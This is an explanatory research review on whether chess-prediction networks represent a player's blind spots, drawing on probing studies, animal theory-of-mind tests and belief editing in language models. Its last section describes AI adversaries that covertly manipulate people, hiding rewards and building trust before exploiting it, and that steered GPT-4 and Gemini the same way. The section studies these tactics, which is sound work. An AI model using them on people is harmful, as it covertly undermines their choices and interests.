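The 14.4% measures how often Maia-2 agreed with the engine's best move, not with the moves people played, and the researchers chose positions that the lowest setting always gets wrong. It is therefore not Maia-2's usual accuracy for weak players. All the correct predictions in this band must come from the other setting in the band, 1100–1199. In the highest band reported, 1800–1999, the new output layers raised accuracy only slightly, from 89.4% to 91.2%.

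The fourth row is the most informative because its output layers were trained only on activations from the highest rating setting, yet they recovered almost as many best moves at the lowest ratings. These layers could not have learned to exploit some peculiarity of the low-rating activations, as a layer trained at all ratings might have. The information that identifies the best move at 2000 is therefore also present in the activations at 1100.

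Jiao and colleagues tested each new layer on positions chosen for other concepts, to check whether the layers had become better at chess in general. On average, the layers did worse on these positions than the original network in every rating band from 1200 up. The researchers conclude that each layer had learned to act on its own concept.

The layers may instead have learned a cruder rule. Every position used to train or test a layer contained its concept, and the best move always dealt with it. A layer for threats on b2 could therefore learn to rescue whatever stands on b2, whether or not it is attacked. This rule would work well on the layer's own positions and badly on others, which is the pattern the researchers found. It cannot explain the whole improvement, because there are usually several ways to rescue a piece and only one counts as correct. Testing the layer on positions where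 the piece on b2 is safe would show how much it relies on the threat itself.

Amplifying features partly avoids this problem because it leaves the output layer unchanged. It is also more direct evidence that the low-rating activations contain information about the threat. Multiplying an inactive feature by 20 still gives zero, so the features that changed the move must already have been active at the low setting. But this also weakens the control, because only a few of the 16,384 features are active in any position. Most randomly chosen features would have been zero, and multiplying them would have done nothing. Features that were just as active but unrelated to the concept would have made a fairer comparison.

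With amplification, the probes' average accuracy rose by 0.86 percentage points, just within the one-point margin that the researchers treated as no practical change.

### Where the rating takes effect

Jiao and colleagues favour the second hypothesis but do not claim it is the only mechanism. They note that their experiments show what can be recovered from the activations, not how Maia-2 normally adjusts to the rating. They think the result matters for testing AI systems, because a model may be able to do more than it does under one set of instructions. But they do not claim that language models work like Maia-2, or that language models are deliberately hiding their abilities when they give weak answers.

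Maia-2 must adjust for rating before its output layer, because that layer is the same for every rating and does not receive the ratings separately. When the predicted move changes between the low and high settings, the activations reaching the output layer must therefore differ. The probes show that this difference hardly affects the encoding of the 172 board facts. If Maia-2 has a variable for what players overlook, it should be part of this difference, but nobody has identified what the difference encodes.

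*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examined the corresponding adjustment in Maia-3. Each of Maia-3's eight layers has 16 attention heads, which work in parallel and pass information between squares. Litman removed the heads one at a time, at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much each removal changed the score of a particular move. The main test used forks, in which one piece attacks the enemy king and queen at once.

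As the rating rose, the average depth of the most important heads increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by slightly more than half a layer for forks by other pieces. One head in the third layer contributed about the same amount at every rating, but two deeper heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700. One of these two seems to connect valuable pieces with the squares from which a knight could fork them.

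The shift also appeared, to a smaller extent, for blunders, which became less likely as the rating rose, so it was not simply growing confidence in good moves. It was about the same for puzzles with checkmate in one, two and three moves, so it does not mean that Maia-3 calculates further ahead for stronger players.

In Maia-3, a higher rating gives certain pattern detectors more influence over the move. This fits the idea that the rating controls how strongly a threat or an opportunity affects the prediction. But the deeper heads may also compute something at high ratings that the network barely computes at low ones, which would be closer to the first hypothesis. Like the probes, Litman's experiments measure how the network processes moves and pieces, not how it represents what a player has noticed.

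### Two explanations for an ignored threat

Suppose Maia-2 encodes the threat to White's queen at every rating but still predicts the pawn push for weak players. It might represent that White has probably missed the bishop and therefore lower the probability of the queen moves, which would make that representation a crude player-state variable. Or a low rating might only weaken the threat's effect on the predicted move, without the network representing what White has seen.

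The earlier figures for the queen position show that both mechanisms can produce the same prediction. A network that represents the chance of noticing the threat gets 33.8% for the pawn push by taking a weighted average of the push's probability when White has missed the threat (55%) and when White has noticed it (2%).

A network with only a weakened link could do the calculation in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. Without any threat, the log-odds of the pawn push would be 0.20, or a probability of 55%. A threat at full strength would lower the log-odds by 4.09, reducing the probability to 2%. If the rating input reduces the effect of threats to 21% of full strength, the log-odds fall by only 0.87, to −0.67, which is again 33.8%. Raising the rating increases the chance of noticing in the first network and the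 strength of the link in the second.

Every result that Jiao and colleagues report is consistent with both networks. Both encode the threat at all ratings, so probes would find it in either. A new output layer could recover the best move from the first network by giving no weight to the estimate of what White has noticed, and from the second by giving the threat more weight. Amplifying the threat's features could also overcome the discount in either network.

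More probes of the same kind would not help, because all 172 concepts describe the board. Jiao and colleagues chose concepts whose answers would stay the same when the rating changed, which made it possible to compare settings. A variable for what White has overlooked would have to change with the rating, since stronger players overlook less, so the design excluded it. Choosing between the two explanations requires an input that changes what White has noticed but not the board or the rating.

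One reason to expect something closer to attribution is that people surely miss some threats more often than others. A bishop on the far side of the board, for example, is easier to overlook than a pawn next to the queen. A network that weakened the link equally for all threats at a given rating would predict that players miss both equally often, and would lose accuracy. Training should therefore push Maia-2 to vary the link's strength with how hard the threat is to see as well as with the player's rating, which would make that strength close to an estimate of the chance that the player notices the threat.

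Jiao and colleagues do not compare hidden threats with obvious ones, so it is unknown whether Maia-2 does this. Even if it does, the estimate might affect only how much this one threat counts towards the next move. By Whiten's criterion, a variable for White's ignorance should respond to many signs and have many consequences, and Maia-2 receives almost none of those signs.

Jiao and colleagues reach a related conclusion about simulated students, which some researchers use to test teaching materials. A simulated student that makes a beginner's mistakes may still contain knowledge that the beginner lacks, so its mistakes alone do not show that it models what a real student knows.

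### Good moves that Leela finds and discards

A network that registers a threat and predicts that White will ignore it does not necessarily represent White as not having seen it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes a similar gap between knowledge and output in Leela, a network that learns from games against itself and has no human player to represent. For each position, Leela learns to match how often a search through possible continuations visits each move.

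To find which move Leela ranked highest at each layer, Sandmann and colleagues switched off the later layers' contributions and passed the intermediate activations to the normal output stage. In many chess puzzles with one clearly best move, that move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles. They kept only positions that are hard to solve without looking ahead, which left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles were forced checkmates.

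Leela's middle layers did not arrive at the correct moves by chance. Leela also has an output that estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. The network also contained information about later moves in the winning line, which affected the score of the correct move. A single attention connection carries information from the destination square of the player's second move in that line to the destination square of the first. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting this connection had a larger effect than cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same head at once.

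Leela seems to discard these moves because it has learned to prefer safe ones. Most of the solutions (87.3%) involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move. Its last layers also gave more weight to king safety and to reducing the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations in one late layer to make Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, Leela solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

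This evidence for a preference for safety is indirect, because the researchers measured safety with formulas from an old version of Stockfish and could not say how the network implements the preference. They also intervened on only one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in the other versions of Leela they examined.

In both Leela and Maia-2, the activations contain what is needed for the best move, but the network outputs a worse one. Strengthening or weakening the right features often brings the best move back. A general preference for safe moves is enough to explain this in Leela, without any representation of a player who has overlooked something. The same findings in Maia-2 therefore cannot show that it represents White as having overlooked something.

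However, only Leela's gap is a mistake by the standard of the network's own training. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average. When Maia-2 predicts that a player rated 1100 will leave the queen attacked, its training rewards the prediction, because many such players do. Maia-2 must therefore have learned, in some form, how often players of each rating neglect threats. Leela's training never required this.

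## Experiments that would separate the two kinds of model

To tell whether a network represents a player's blind spot or just responds less strongly to threats, researchers need an experiment that changes only what the player has noticed. Psychologists have already built experiments like this for apes and infants.

### The goggles test

*Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) proposed what became known as the goggles test. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque. From a distance they differ only in their rims, which are red on one pair and blue on the other. The chimpanzee never sees anyone else wear them before the test. It is also trained on a task in which a third person hides food in a container while one trainer stays in the room and another leaves. Both trainers then point to a container, and the chimpanzee learns to get the food by following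 the one who stayed. In the test both trainers stay, but one wears the see-through goggles and the other the opaque ones. Rewards on these trials favour neither trainer, so the chimpanzee cannot learn from them which one to follow.

A chimpanzee that follows the trainer in the see-through goggles cannot be using a rule about how people in red or blue rims behave, because it had never seen anyone wear them before the test. It can rely only on what it could see when it wore the goggles itself.

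*Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others* (Meltzoff and Brooks, 2008) tested the idea on 96 infants aged 12 months. At that age, infants look where an adult with open eyes is looking and ignore the head turns of an adult with closed eyes, but they do not yet understand blindfolds. One group spent about seven minutes playing a game with an experimenter in which an opaque cloth blocked their view of a toy. A second group played with a cloth that had a window in it, and a third handled the cloth on a table. An adult then put on an opaque blindfold and turned towards one of two objects. Infants in the first group followed the turn less often than those in the other two. In a second experiment, 18-month-olds who had tried on a trick blindfold that looked opaque but was see-through were more likely than other infants to follow a blindfolded adult's gaze.

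Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, combined the test with a false belief. They showed 47 apes a cloth screen at close range. About half the apes could see objects through it and the rest could not, but the two kinds of screen looked the same from afar. All the apes then watched the same video, in which an actor saw an ape-like character hide an object in one of two boxes, then went behind a screen that looked like the one they had been shown. The character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the actor came back and reached between the boxes, apes that had seen the opaque screen looked longer at the first box, where the actor would wrongly expect the object to be. The other apes showed no preference.

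This is fairly weak evidence. Only 30 of the apes looked at either box during the reach, and the difference between the groups (p = 0.033) appeared in total looking time but not in which box the apes looked at first. Similar experiments with human infants have also been hard to repeat. Tests of whether children recognise ignorance seem to hold up better than tests of false belief, and ignorance is also the closer match to a blind spot. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) fully replicated one of these ignorance tests with two-year-olds.

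*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* tested ravens with no competitor present, so they had no head or eyes to read. The ravens first used a peephole to watch a person hide food in the next room. Later they hid food themselves while a loudspeaker in that room played raven calls. The nine birds finished hiding their food sooner, and returned to improve the hiding places less often, when the peephole was open than when both the peephole and the windows were closed. As a group, however, they did not significantly favour the parts of the room that were out of view of the peephole.

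### Line of sight and the observer's own attention

In a commentary published with Heyes's proposal, Gergely Csibra argued that the test was both too hard and too easy. An animal could attribute beliefs to others and still fail, if it never connected those beliefs to its own experience. Another could pass with no idea that seeing changes what anyone believes, by learning which goggles block the line between a person's eyes and an object, much as one learns what a camera can record. Kano and colleagues accept that such a rule could explain their result, if apes expect people to search where they last had a clear line of sight to the object.

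This objection mostly doesn't apply to chess, because a rule about lines of sight can't distinguish a player who has missed the bishop from one who has noticed it.

A second objection matters more for networks. Heyes suggested that in an earlier blindfold experiment, the two groups of infants might have differed in how well they watched the toy disappear. Their predictions would then reflect what they themselves knew, not what they attributed to the actor. Kano and colleagues checked for this by measuring how long the apes looked at the boxes and the screen during each event, and found no difference between the groups. An edit to a chess network could have the same problem. It might make the network predict the pawn push by erasing the bishop's attack from the network's encoding of the board, which would leave no threat for White to overlook.

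### Editing a character's beliefs in a language model

The clearest evidence that researchers can edit a network's representation of what another person knows comes from language models. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses simple stories written for the study. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if the character could not know.

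They ran Llama-3-70B on pairs of stories and copied activations from the second story's run into the first's. Suppose the first story mentions beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. The second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, and its correct answer is tea, the drink it mentions first. Copying the activations at the end of the prompt from layers after the 56th changed the answer from coffee to tea in all 80 cases. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 changed it to beer, which is the correct answer to neither story. The activations in those layers evidently hold a pointer to the first drink, which later layers use to retrieve whichever drink comes first in the current story.

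That result alone is weak evidence about belief, since the model could use the same pointer to answer what Carla poured into the cup. Another experiment comes closer to the blind spot. Some stories include a sentence on whether Bob can observe Carla. If he can't, the model answers "unknown" when asked what he believes is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues replaced the activations for that sentence with those from a story in which he can observe her, and the answer changed to the drink in the cup. The swap worked in layers 10 to 23. It changed the information about whether Bob could observe Carla but not the sentence about her filling the cup.

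Prakash and colleagues found similar results for this mechanism in a smaller model and a larger one. They also cite Zhu and colleagues, who used linear probes to read different characters' beliefs from a model's activations and changed its performance by editing those activations. But these models had an easier task than a chess network would. The stories state who can see whom, and the main experiments used only questions that the model already answered correctly.

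### Four requirements for a player-state variable

The animal experiments and the edits to language models suggest what researchers should demand before they conclude that a chess network represents what a player has noticed:

1. The variable can take different values for two players when the board and the rating are the same. A variable that cannot do this describes the position or a trait.
2. It depends on what the player had the chance to notice. A warning that reaches White should change it, while a warning that reaches only the spectators should not.
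3. Editing it leaves the network's own encoding of the board intact, which researchers can check with probes for board facts, as Jiao and colleagues did after their edits.
4. Editing it changes the predicted moves wherever the belief matters and nowhere else.

The fourth requirement rules out some variables that meet the first three. One example is a variable that encodes "White will leave the queen attacked again". It differs between players in the same position, a warning changes it, and editing it does not alter the network's representation of the board, so it meets the first three requirements. It fails the fourth because a player who has not seen the diagonal will also make other mistakes, such as moving a rook onto it, and this variable has no bearing on them.

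None of this requires the network to have a full concept of belief. Kano and colleagues discuss a proposal by Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill that infants have a minimal system for mindreading, which tracks what a person has encountered and where, but not how the person thinks of it. A variable for whether White has registered the bishop would be about as simple, and it would be enough to predict the blunder.

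### A proposed experiment in chess

The following proposed design combines published methods, and its numbers are invented. It uses artificial players because their programmer can record exactly what each one has noticed.

Every player has the same rating and the same 40% chance of noticing when a bishop's diagonal opens against them. A player who misses it keeps missing it until warned. An existing human-move predictor, such as Maia-2, could supply the moves. It would receive the real board for players who have seen the bishop and a copy with a black pawn in the bishop's place for those who have not. The blind spot then affects every decision that involves the diagonal, and no player is more careless than another.

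Like Allie, a second network learns to predict these players' moves from the full sequence of moves in each game. It never receives the record of what the players noticed. The sequence also includes arrows drawn on the board. Green arrows appear on the player's screen and always make the player notice the line they mark. Red arrows appear only on the spectators' screens and have no effect.

The most important games reach the queen position by different routes. They could start a little earlier, with White's pawn on h3, Black's knight still on f6 and a black pawn on a7.

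- New attack: Black pushes the a-pawn to a6, White plays the pawn to h4, and Black moves the knight to d7, which opens the diagonal.
- Ignored attack: Black moves the knight first, White plays the pawn to h4 anyway, and Black pushes the a-pawn.
- Warning: the moves are those of the ignored attack, but a green arrow from g7 to b2 then appears on White's screen.

All three end in the same position with White to move. In these games the program picks Black's moves at random, so Black's failure to take the queen carries no information about White.

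Suppose that the earlier figures for the pawn push, 55% from a player who has missed the diagonal and 2% from one who has seen it, also apply to the push to h4. The probability of a push to h5 is then 34% for the new attack, as before. After an ignored attack, the push to h4 has raised the probability of a blind spot to 97.6%, so the probability of a push to h5 is 0.976 × 0.55 + 0.024 × 0.02, or 54%. After the warning, it is 2%.

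The next step is to train a linear probe on the programmer's records to predict from the activations whether the player has seen the diagonal. No probe could be right every time, because the moves do not fully reveal what the player noticed. The best possible estimates of the probability that the player has seen the diagonal are 40% for the new attack, 2% for the ignored attack and 100% after the warning, and a good probe should come close to all three. A control network would learn from players whose attention lapses independently on each move, as in model A. These players have no lasting blind spots, so a probe that appears to find one in the control network must be picking up something else.

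Researchers would then edit the variable. In games with a warning, they could shift the activations towards "has not seen the diagonal", or replace them with activations from a game with an ignored attack, as Prakash and colleagues did with their stories. The predicted probability of the pawn push should rise from 2% towards 55%. Editing several other variables would produce the same rise, but the edits would differ in their other effects.

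| What the edited variable encodes | Rook to d4, after an exchange of queens | Rescue of a knight that a pawn attacks elsewhere | Black's capture of the queen, after White's pawn push |
|---|---|---|---|
| White will leave the queen attacked again | No change | No change | No change |
| White is playing carelessly | More likely | Less likely | No change |
| The bishop's line is blocked | More likely | No change | Less likely |
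| White has not seen the diagonal | More likely | No change | No change |

The rook column tests whether the variable matters beyond the queen. On d4 the rook would stand on the bishop's diagonal, and only a player who has missed the bishop would willingly put it there. The exchange of queens should be forced, since a player who moves the queen voluntarily may have done so because of the bishop. The knight column would reveal a general variable for strength or care, such as the skill vector that Karvonen found. The last column shows whether the edit damaged the network's encoding of the board. Black should play normally in the games given to the network for this test. Because the network processes the game as a sequence, the edited activations still affect its prediction of Black's reply. If the edit changed only White's view, the network should still predict that Black takes the queen.

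The arrows allow a test without any editing. The training set would leave out every game in which an arrow comes before a chance to put another piece on the diagonal. In the test, the queens are already gone, an arrow marks the diagonal, and White could play the rook to d4. A network that has learned only "after a green arrow, White saves the queen" should not change its prediction. One with a single variable for the diagonal should lower the probability of the rook move after a green arrow but not after a red one. As in the goggles test, an arbitrary colour gets its meaning in one setting and is tested in another, but here the network learns that meaning from other players' behaviour rather than from its own experience. A network with a sufficiently general rule about green arrows would also pass, so the test works best alongside the edits.

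### From artificial players to people

If the experiment succeeded, it would show that training on moves alone can produce a player-state variable and that these methods can find it. It wouldn't show that a network trained on human games has one. People notice things gradually, forget them, or see a threat but misjudge it, and nobody has a record of when each of these happens.

Clock times are the easiest substitute for that record to obtain. Lichess stores one for every move, and Tarun Kumar S trained Otter on 117 million games that include them. A quick reply suggests that White has not seen the bishop, and a long pause followed by a queen move suggests that White has. But White may also move quickly out of confidence, or pause to plan the attack. Researchers would also have to withhold clock times from the network, so that a probe could not just recover the times the network was given.

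Eye tracking gives more direct evidence, mainly of what a player missed. A player who never looks near the diagonal has probably missed it, but looking straight at the bishop doesn't guarantee that a player registers what it attacks. Eye tracking also loses a lot of data. In Kano and colleagues' study, 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither box. A laboratory could collect thousands of labelled positions at most, far too few to train a move predictor. The network would have to learn from ordinary games, with the labelled positions reserved for training and testing the probe.

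Researchers could also have the program hide the board just after White moves and ask White which white pieces Black can capture. The question would alert White to the threat, so the game would have to stop there, or at least yield no further labels for it. Asking later is less intrusive, but by then White may have lost the queen and may claim to have noticed the threat beforehand.

Warning players at random would avoid the need for labels. A chess site could show an arrow to a random half of the players whose queen has just come under attack, then compare the warned players' moves with the edited network's predictions for the same positions. A network edited to "has seen the diagonal" should have a lower average loss on those moves than the unedited network, whether the unedited network's rating input is left unchanged or raised to 2000. The edit and the higher rating both make the pawn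 push less likely, but the higher rating also shifts the prediction towards the moves that strong players prefer. A warned player rated 1100 will presumably still choose like a player rated 1100 when deciding between moving the queen and blocking with the knight.

An arrow is also a warning that something is wrong, which might make players more careful everywhere. Showing some players arrows along harmless lines would measure that effect.

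### What a null result would show

With artificial players, the network's predictions help interpret a failed probe. If the network assigns the pawn push probabilities of about 34%, 54% and 2% after the three histories, its activations must contain information that distinguishes them. The probe may have been trained on the wrong layer, or the network may store the information in a form that a linear probe cannot decode. If the three predictions are the same, the network has not learned to use the history, and a larger network or more games might change that.

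A failed edit is harder to interpret. In the stories about Bob and Carla, Prakash and colleagues found that between layers 24 and 31, the answer did not change when they replaced only the activations for the sentence about who can see whom, or only those for the question and answer. It did change when they replaced both at once. They think that by this stage the model has made two copies of the information, which must match before it can retrieve what Bob knows. Someone who had edited only one place in those layers would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the information. A chess network might also keep several copies of what White has noticed.

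A null result on human games would be more informative if the same probes and edits had already worked on a network of the same design trained on artificial players. The null result would then suggest that learning the variable did too little to improve predictions of human moves. This is quite possible, because the game's history improved Maia-3's predictions so little. The result would also be evidence against the claim that accurate move prediction by itself produces a model of what players notice. It would not show that such a network can't learn one, since the variable might be more useful for a different training task.

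Null results in animals have the same limit. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs failed a test of this type, but Csibra pointed out that an animal could fail and still attribute mental states in some other way.

Even adults can show no sign of tracking what someone else sees. Conway, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task*, asked people whether a number matched the dots they could see in a picture of a room. People usually answer more slowly when a figure in the room faces a different number of dots, and some psychologists believe this is because they automatically represent the figure's view. Participants first looked through two telescopes, one of which made the dots disappear. The telescopes were then placed in front of the figure. If participants had been tracking what the figure saw, the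 telescope that hid the dots should have changed the pattern of delays. The experiment, with 43 adults, gave no evidence that it did. Adults can work out what someone sees through a telescope, but this task didn't require them to. Predicting the next move may not often require a network to work out what a player sees, either.

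## Steering people with a model of their choices

Several experiments have tested how well a system can manipulate people using a model fitted only to their choices. Manipulation might seem to require more knowledge of people's minds than predicting their moves does, since a manipulator works on what the target believes and wants.

### What counts as manipulation

According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), definitions of manipulation draw on four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

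A system has an incentive to change a person if that would raise its reward in training. To find such incentives, researchers can draw a diagram of what affects what and look for a path from the system's actions, through the person's beliefs or behaviour, to the system's reward. If a chess program is rewarded for winning queens, one such path runs through White's attention, though the program may never learn to exploit it.

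Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this does not imply that the system has a theory of mind. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a more exact test: an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently if that outcome were guaranteed anyway. In its example, a defender who is usually strong but occasionally weak always stands firm, so that an attacker never learns when to strike. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would retreat when weak, so the defender intends to prevent the attack.

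Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

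Harm is the most contested element, because someone has to decide which changes are bad. A program that sequences maths exercises to help students learn faster is designed to change their beliefs, but few people would object to it.

Deception requires the deceiver to intend that someone believe something the deceiver believes is false. Carroll and colleagues count it as a special case of manipulation, which can also use true statements. For example, a person can keep a friend from flying by describing real plane crashes.

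Deception is defined by the target's beliefs, while manipulation may concern only the target's behaviour. But *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* formally defines belief and intention only by how agents behave, so a system could satisfy those definitions without containing any variable that a researcher could identify as the target's belief.

### Predicting responses to the system's own actions

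What steering does require is a comparison between the system's options. If *u*(*y*) is the system's gain when the person makes choice *y*, and later choices don't matter, the best action *a* is the one that maximises

Σ P(*y* | history, do(*a*)) · *u*(*y*),

where the sum is over the person's possible choices. A model can be accurate on ordinary play and still be useless for this.

Suppose that people repeatedly press one of two buttons, and a third of presses earn a reward. People press the same button again 90% of the time after a reward and 75% of the time otherwise, so they repeat 80% of the time overall. One model always gives repetition an 80% chance, while another takes the last outcome into account. Both always predict repetition as the most likely choice, so both are 80% accurate, and their average losses differ by less than 0.02. But only the second model lets a system that controls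 the rewards predict how a reward will affect the next choice.

The figures also have to measure causal effects. If rewards had gone mainly to people who were about to repeat their choice anyway, the 15-point difference would overstate the effect of a reward. Assigning rewards at random removes this problem, because P(*y* | *a*) then equals P(*y* | do(*a*)). An associative model trained on randomised data can therefore be used to answer some causal questions, at least about the kinds of action the experimenter randomised.

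### Training an adversary on simulated people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a learner model to train a program that steers people. They first fitted the model, a recurrent network like the one in the 2019 study of snack choices, to the behavior of people doing a task without interference. Its inputs are the person's last action, the outcome and what is now on the screen. The internal state it carries from one trial to the next is only three to ten numbers, depending on the task.

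They then froze the learner model and used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, against it. The adversary controls the learner model's inputs, such as which choices earn a reward, and is itself rewarded when the model behaves as the researchers want. This training takes hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run on people.

Finally, the adversary faced real participants. In two of the three tasks, the learner model updated its state from each person's actions and outcomes, and the adversary used that state to choose what the person would experience next.

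| Task | People used for fitting | People tested | What the adversary received about the person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-button choice | 484 | 157 | Learner model's state | Target chosen on 70% of trials |
| Go/no-go | 770 | 139 | Nothing | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game, maximum gain | 232 | 209 | Learner model's state | Earned more than random repayments did |
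| Trust game, fairness | 232 | 155 | Learner model's state | Smaller gap in earnings than with random repayments |

A computer had randomised the events in the data used to fit the learner models for the go/no-go task and the trust game, so the models could learn the effects of those events and not just correlations.

### Hiding rewards in the two-button task

In the first task, people chose between two squares on a screen 100 times, and a smiling or sad face told them whether they had won a cent. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, the target. Before each choice it decided whether each square would pay, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. In symbols, it had to maximise

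E[number of trials on which the person chooses the target],

subject to Σ *r*(target) = Σ *r*(other) = 25, where *r* is 1 if the square would pay on a given trial and 0 if not.

The adversary can influence people despite the equal budgets because people see only the outcome of the square they choose. If the adversary assigns a reward to the other square when the person has a 90% chance of choosing the target, the person will probably not see it. If it assigned all 25 of the other square's rewards at such moments, the person would see two or three of them on average, compared with 12 or 13 if they were equally likely to choose either square.

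Dezfouli and colleagues found this tactic by running the trained adversary against the learner model. In one simulation, the adversary rewarded the target repeatedly at the start, then used up the other square's rewards once the simulated person had settled on the target. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which maintained the preference and saved rewards for later. If the simulated person chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. In another simulation, the person tended to return to the target after trying the other square and winning nothing, so the adversary put rewards on the other square just after each such visit.

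Real participants chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with 50% for an even split. The adversary also manipulates them by most of the criteria above. Its training gives it an incentive to change their choices, it plans over the whole session, and participants do not know what it is trying to do. It is less clear whether it deceives them. A participant who concludes that the target has rewarded them more often per press is probably right. They would be wrong to conclude that the other square has fewer rewards to offer, but the adversary's training does not depend on what participants conclude.

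### Does the adversary need the right model?

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against simulated Q-learners, which estimate each square's value from past rewards. It got actual Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but the learner model fitted to people chose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained for people got its own learner model to choose the target 76.4% of the time, but the model fitted to Q-learners chose it only 55.2% of the time. Most of the influence therefore came from tactics suited to a particular kind of learner. Both cross-tests used fitted models, so the Q-learning adversary's effect on real people is unknown.

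An earlier simulation gave a similar result. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein, whose experiment supplied the data on 484 people, looked for the best reward schedule for steering a Q-learner towards a target option. A schedule optimised with the correct model of the learner produced 64% target choices. One optimised with a different model produced 53%, slightly less than the 55% from a simple rule of thumb, which suggests that using a detailed model of the wrong learner can be worse than using no model.

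A good rule of thumb can steer people much better than that. Dan and Loewenstein's group later ran a competition on the same task, with 3,521 participants, in which researchers submitted programs for allocating the rewards. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the winner in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They wrote it by hand, based on the idea that people like regularity. The program first rewards every second press of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the participant tries the other side, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again. The program assigns rewards to the other side only when the target is about to give one too, or at the end of the session.

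The program got 262 participants to make the target choice 69.8% of the time, about the same rate as the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues. It counts presses and contains no model of the participant. Its designers turned a theory about people in general into a few rules.

Participants paired with this program won about as many rewards as they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 on average, and the rest won 24.6. The loss in money is small, but it counts as harm by a simple standard if the preference kept people from finding the other rewards.

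The organisers' report, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that quantitative models shaped choices best. The two findings are compatible because the report apparently covers schedules fixed in advance, whereas the winning program reacts to each choice. AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition*, a press release on the report, says that the best schedule came from CATIE, a model that combines several habits of choice, and clearly beat schedules based on Q-learning.

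The 70% figure is therefore poor evidence that steering requires a fitted model of the person. The learner model offers a way to find tactics automatically for tasks where nobody has a good hunch. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with language models in place of people. After the learner model was refitted to each one, the procedure raised the share of target choices from 57% to 93% for GPT-4 and from 38% to 94% for Gemini 1.5. Both language models were less likely than people to switch after an unrewarded choice, which presumably made it easier to hide rewards from them.

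### Errors and trust

The go/no-go task shows how much an adversary can do without any information about the individual. On each of 350 trials, participants saw a shape and had to press the space bar unless it was the one shape that appeared on only 10% of trials. The adversary chose the order of the shapes to cause as many errors as possible. It received only the trial number and how many of each shape it had already shown, so it used the same strategy on everyone, regardless of their responses.

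People in the fitting data made more errors on the rare shape as the task went on, so the adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end. It still spread them out, because a cluster would have made people more alert. People made 2.2 extra errors each on average, a 23% increase. Dezfouli and colleagues left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the figures describe fairly attentive participants. The adversary could cause these errors using only information about how an average person's attention changes over a session.

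The trust game is closer to ordinary manipulation. In each of ten rounds, the participant receives 20 units and can invest some of them with a partner. The experimenter triples the investment, and the partner decides how much to return. The adversary played the partner and could return 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

One version of the adversary had to maximise its own earnings. It returned a lot in the early rounds, then less and less, and nothing in the last. When a participant invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage a larger investment next time. A person doing this would probably describe it as winning the participant's trust before exploiting it. The adversary learned the strategy from a simpler pattern in the fitting data, which was that people invest more after a generous return.

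The other version had to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. For example, if a participant invested 10 units, returning a third of the resulting 30 would leave each player with 20. Early in the game, this adversary also made generous returns on small investments, because no return can equalise a round's earnings after a very small investment. It steered people as covertly as the first version, but toward equal earnings, so it counts as manipulation only on definitions that do not require harm.

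### Whether the learner model's state is a mental state

There is a good case that the adversary does use a model of the person's mind, because the learner model's state is a crude mental state. Two people on the same trial can have different states, so the state does not merely describe the task. It also depends only on what the person has experienced. The learner model never receives the rewards that a person missed on the other square, while the adversary keeps count of every reward it assigns. The combined system thus holds separate information about where the rewards are and what the person has seen of them, and the adversary exploits the difference when it hides rewards. This difference resembles a blind spot more closely than anything researchers have identified in Maia-2.

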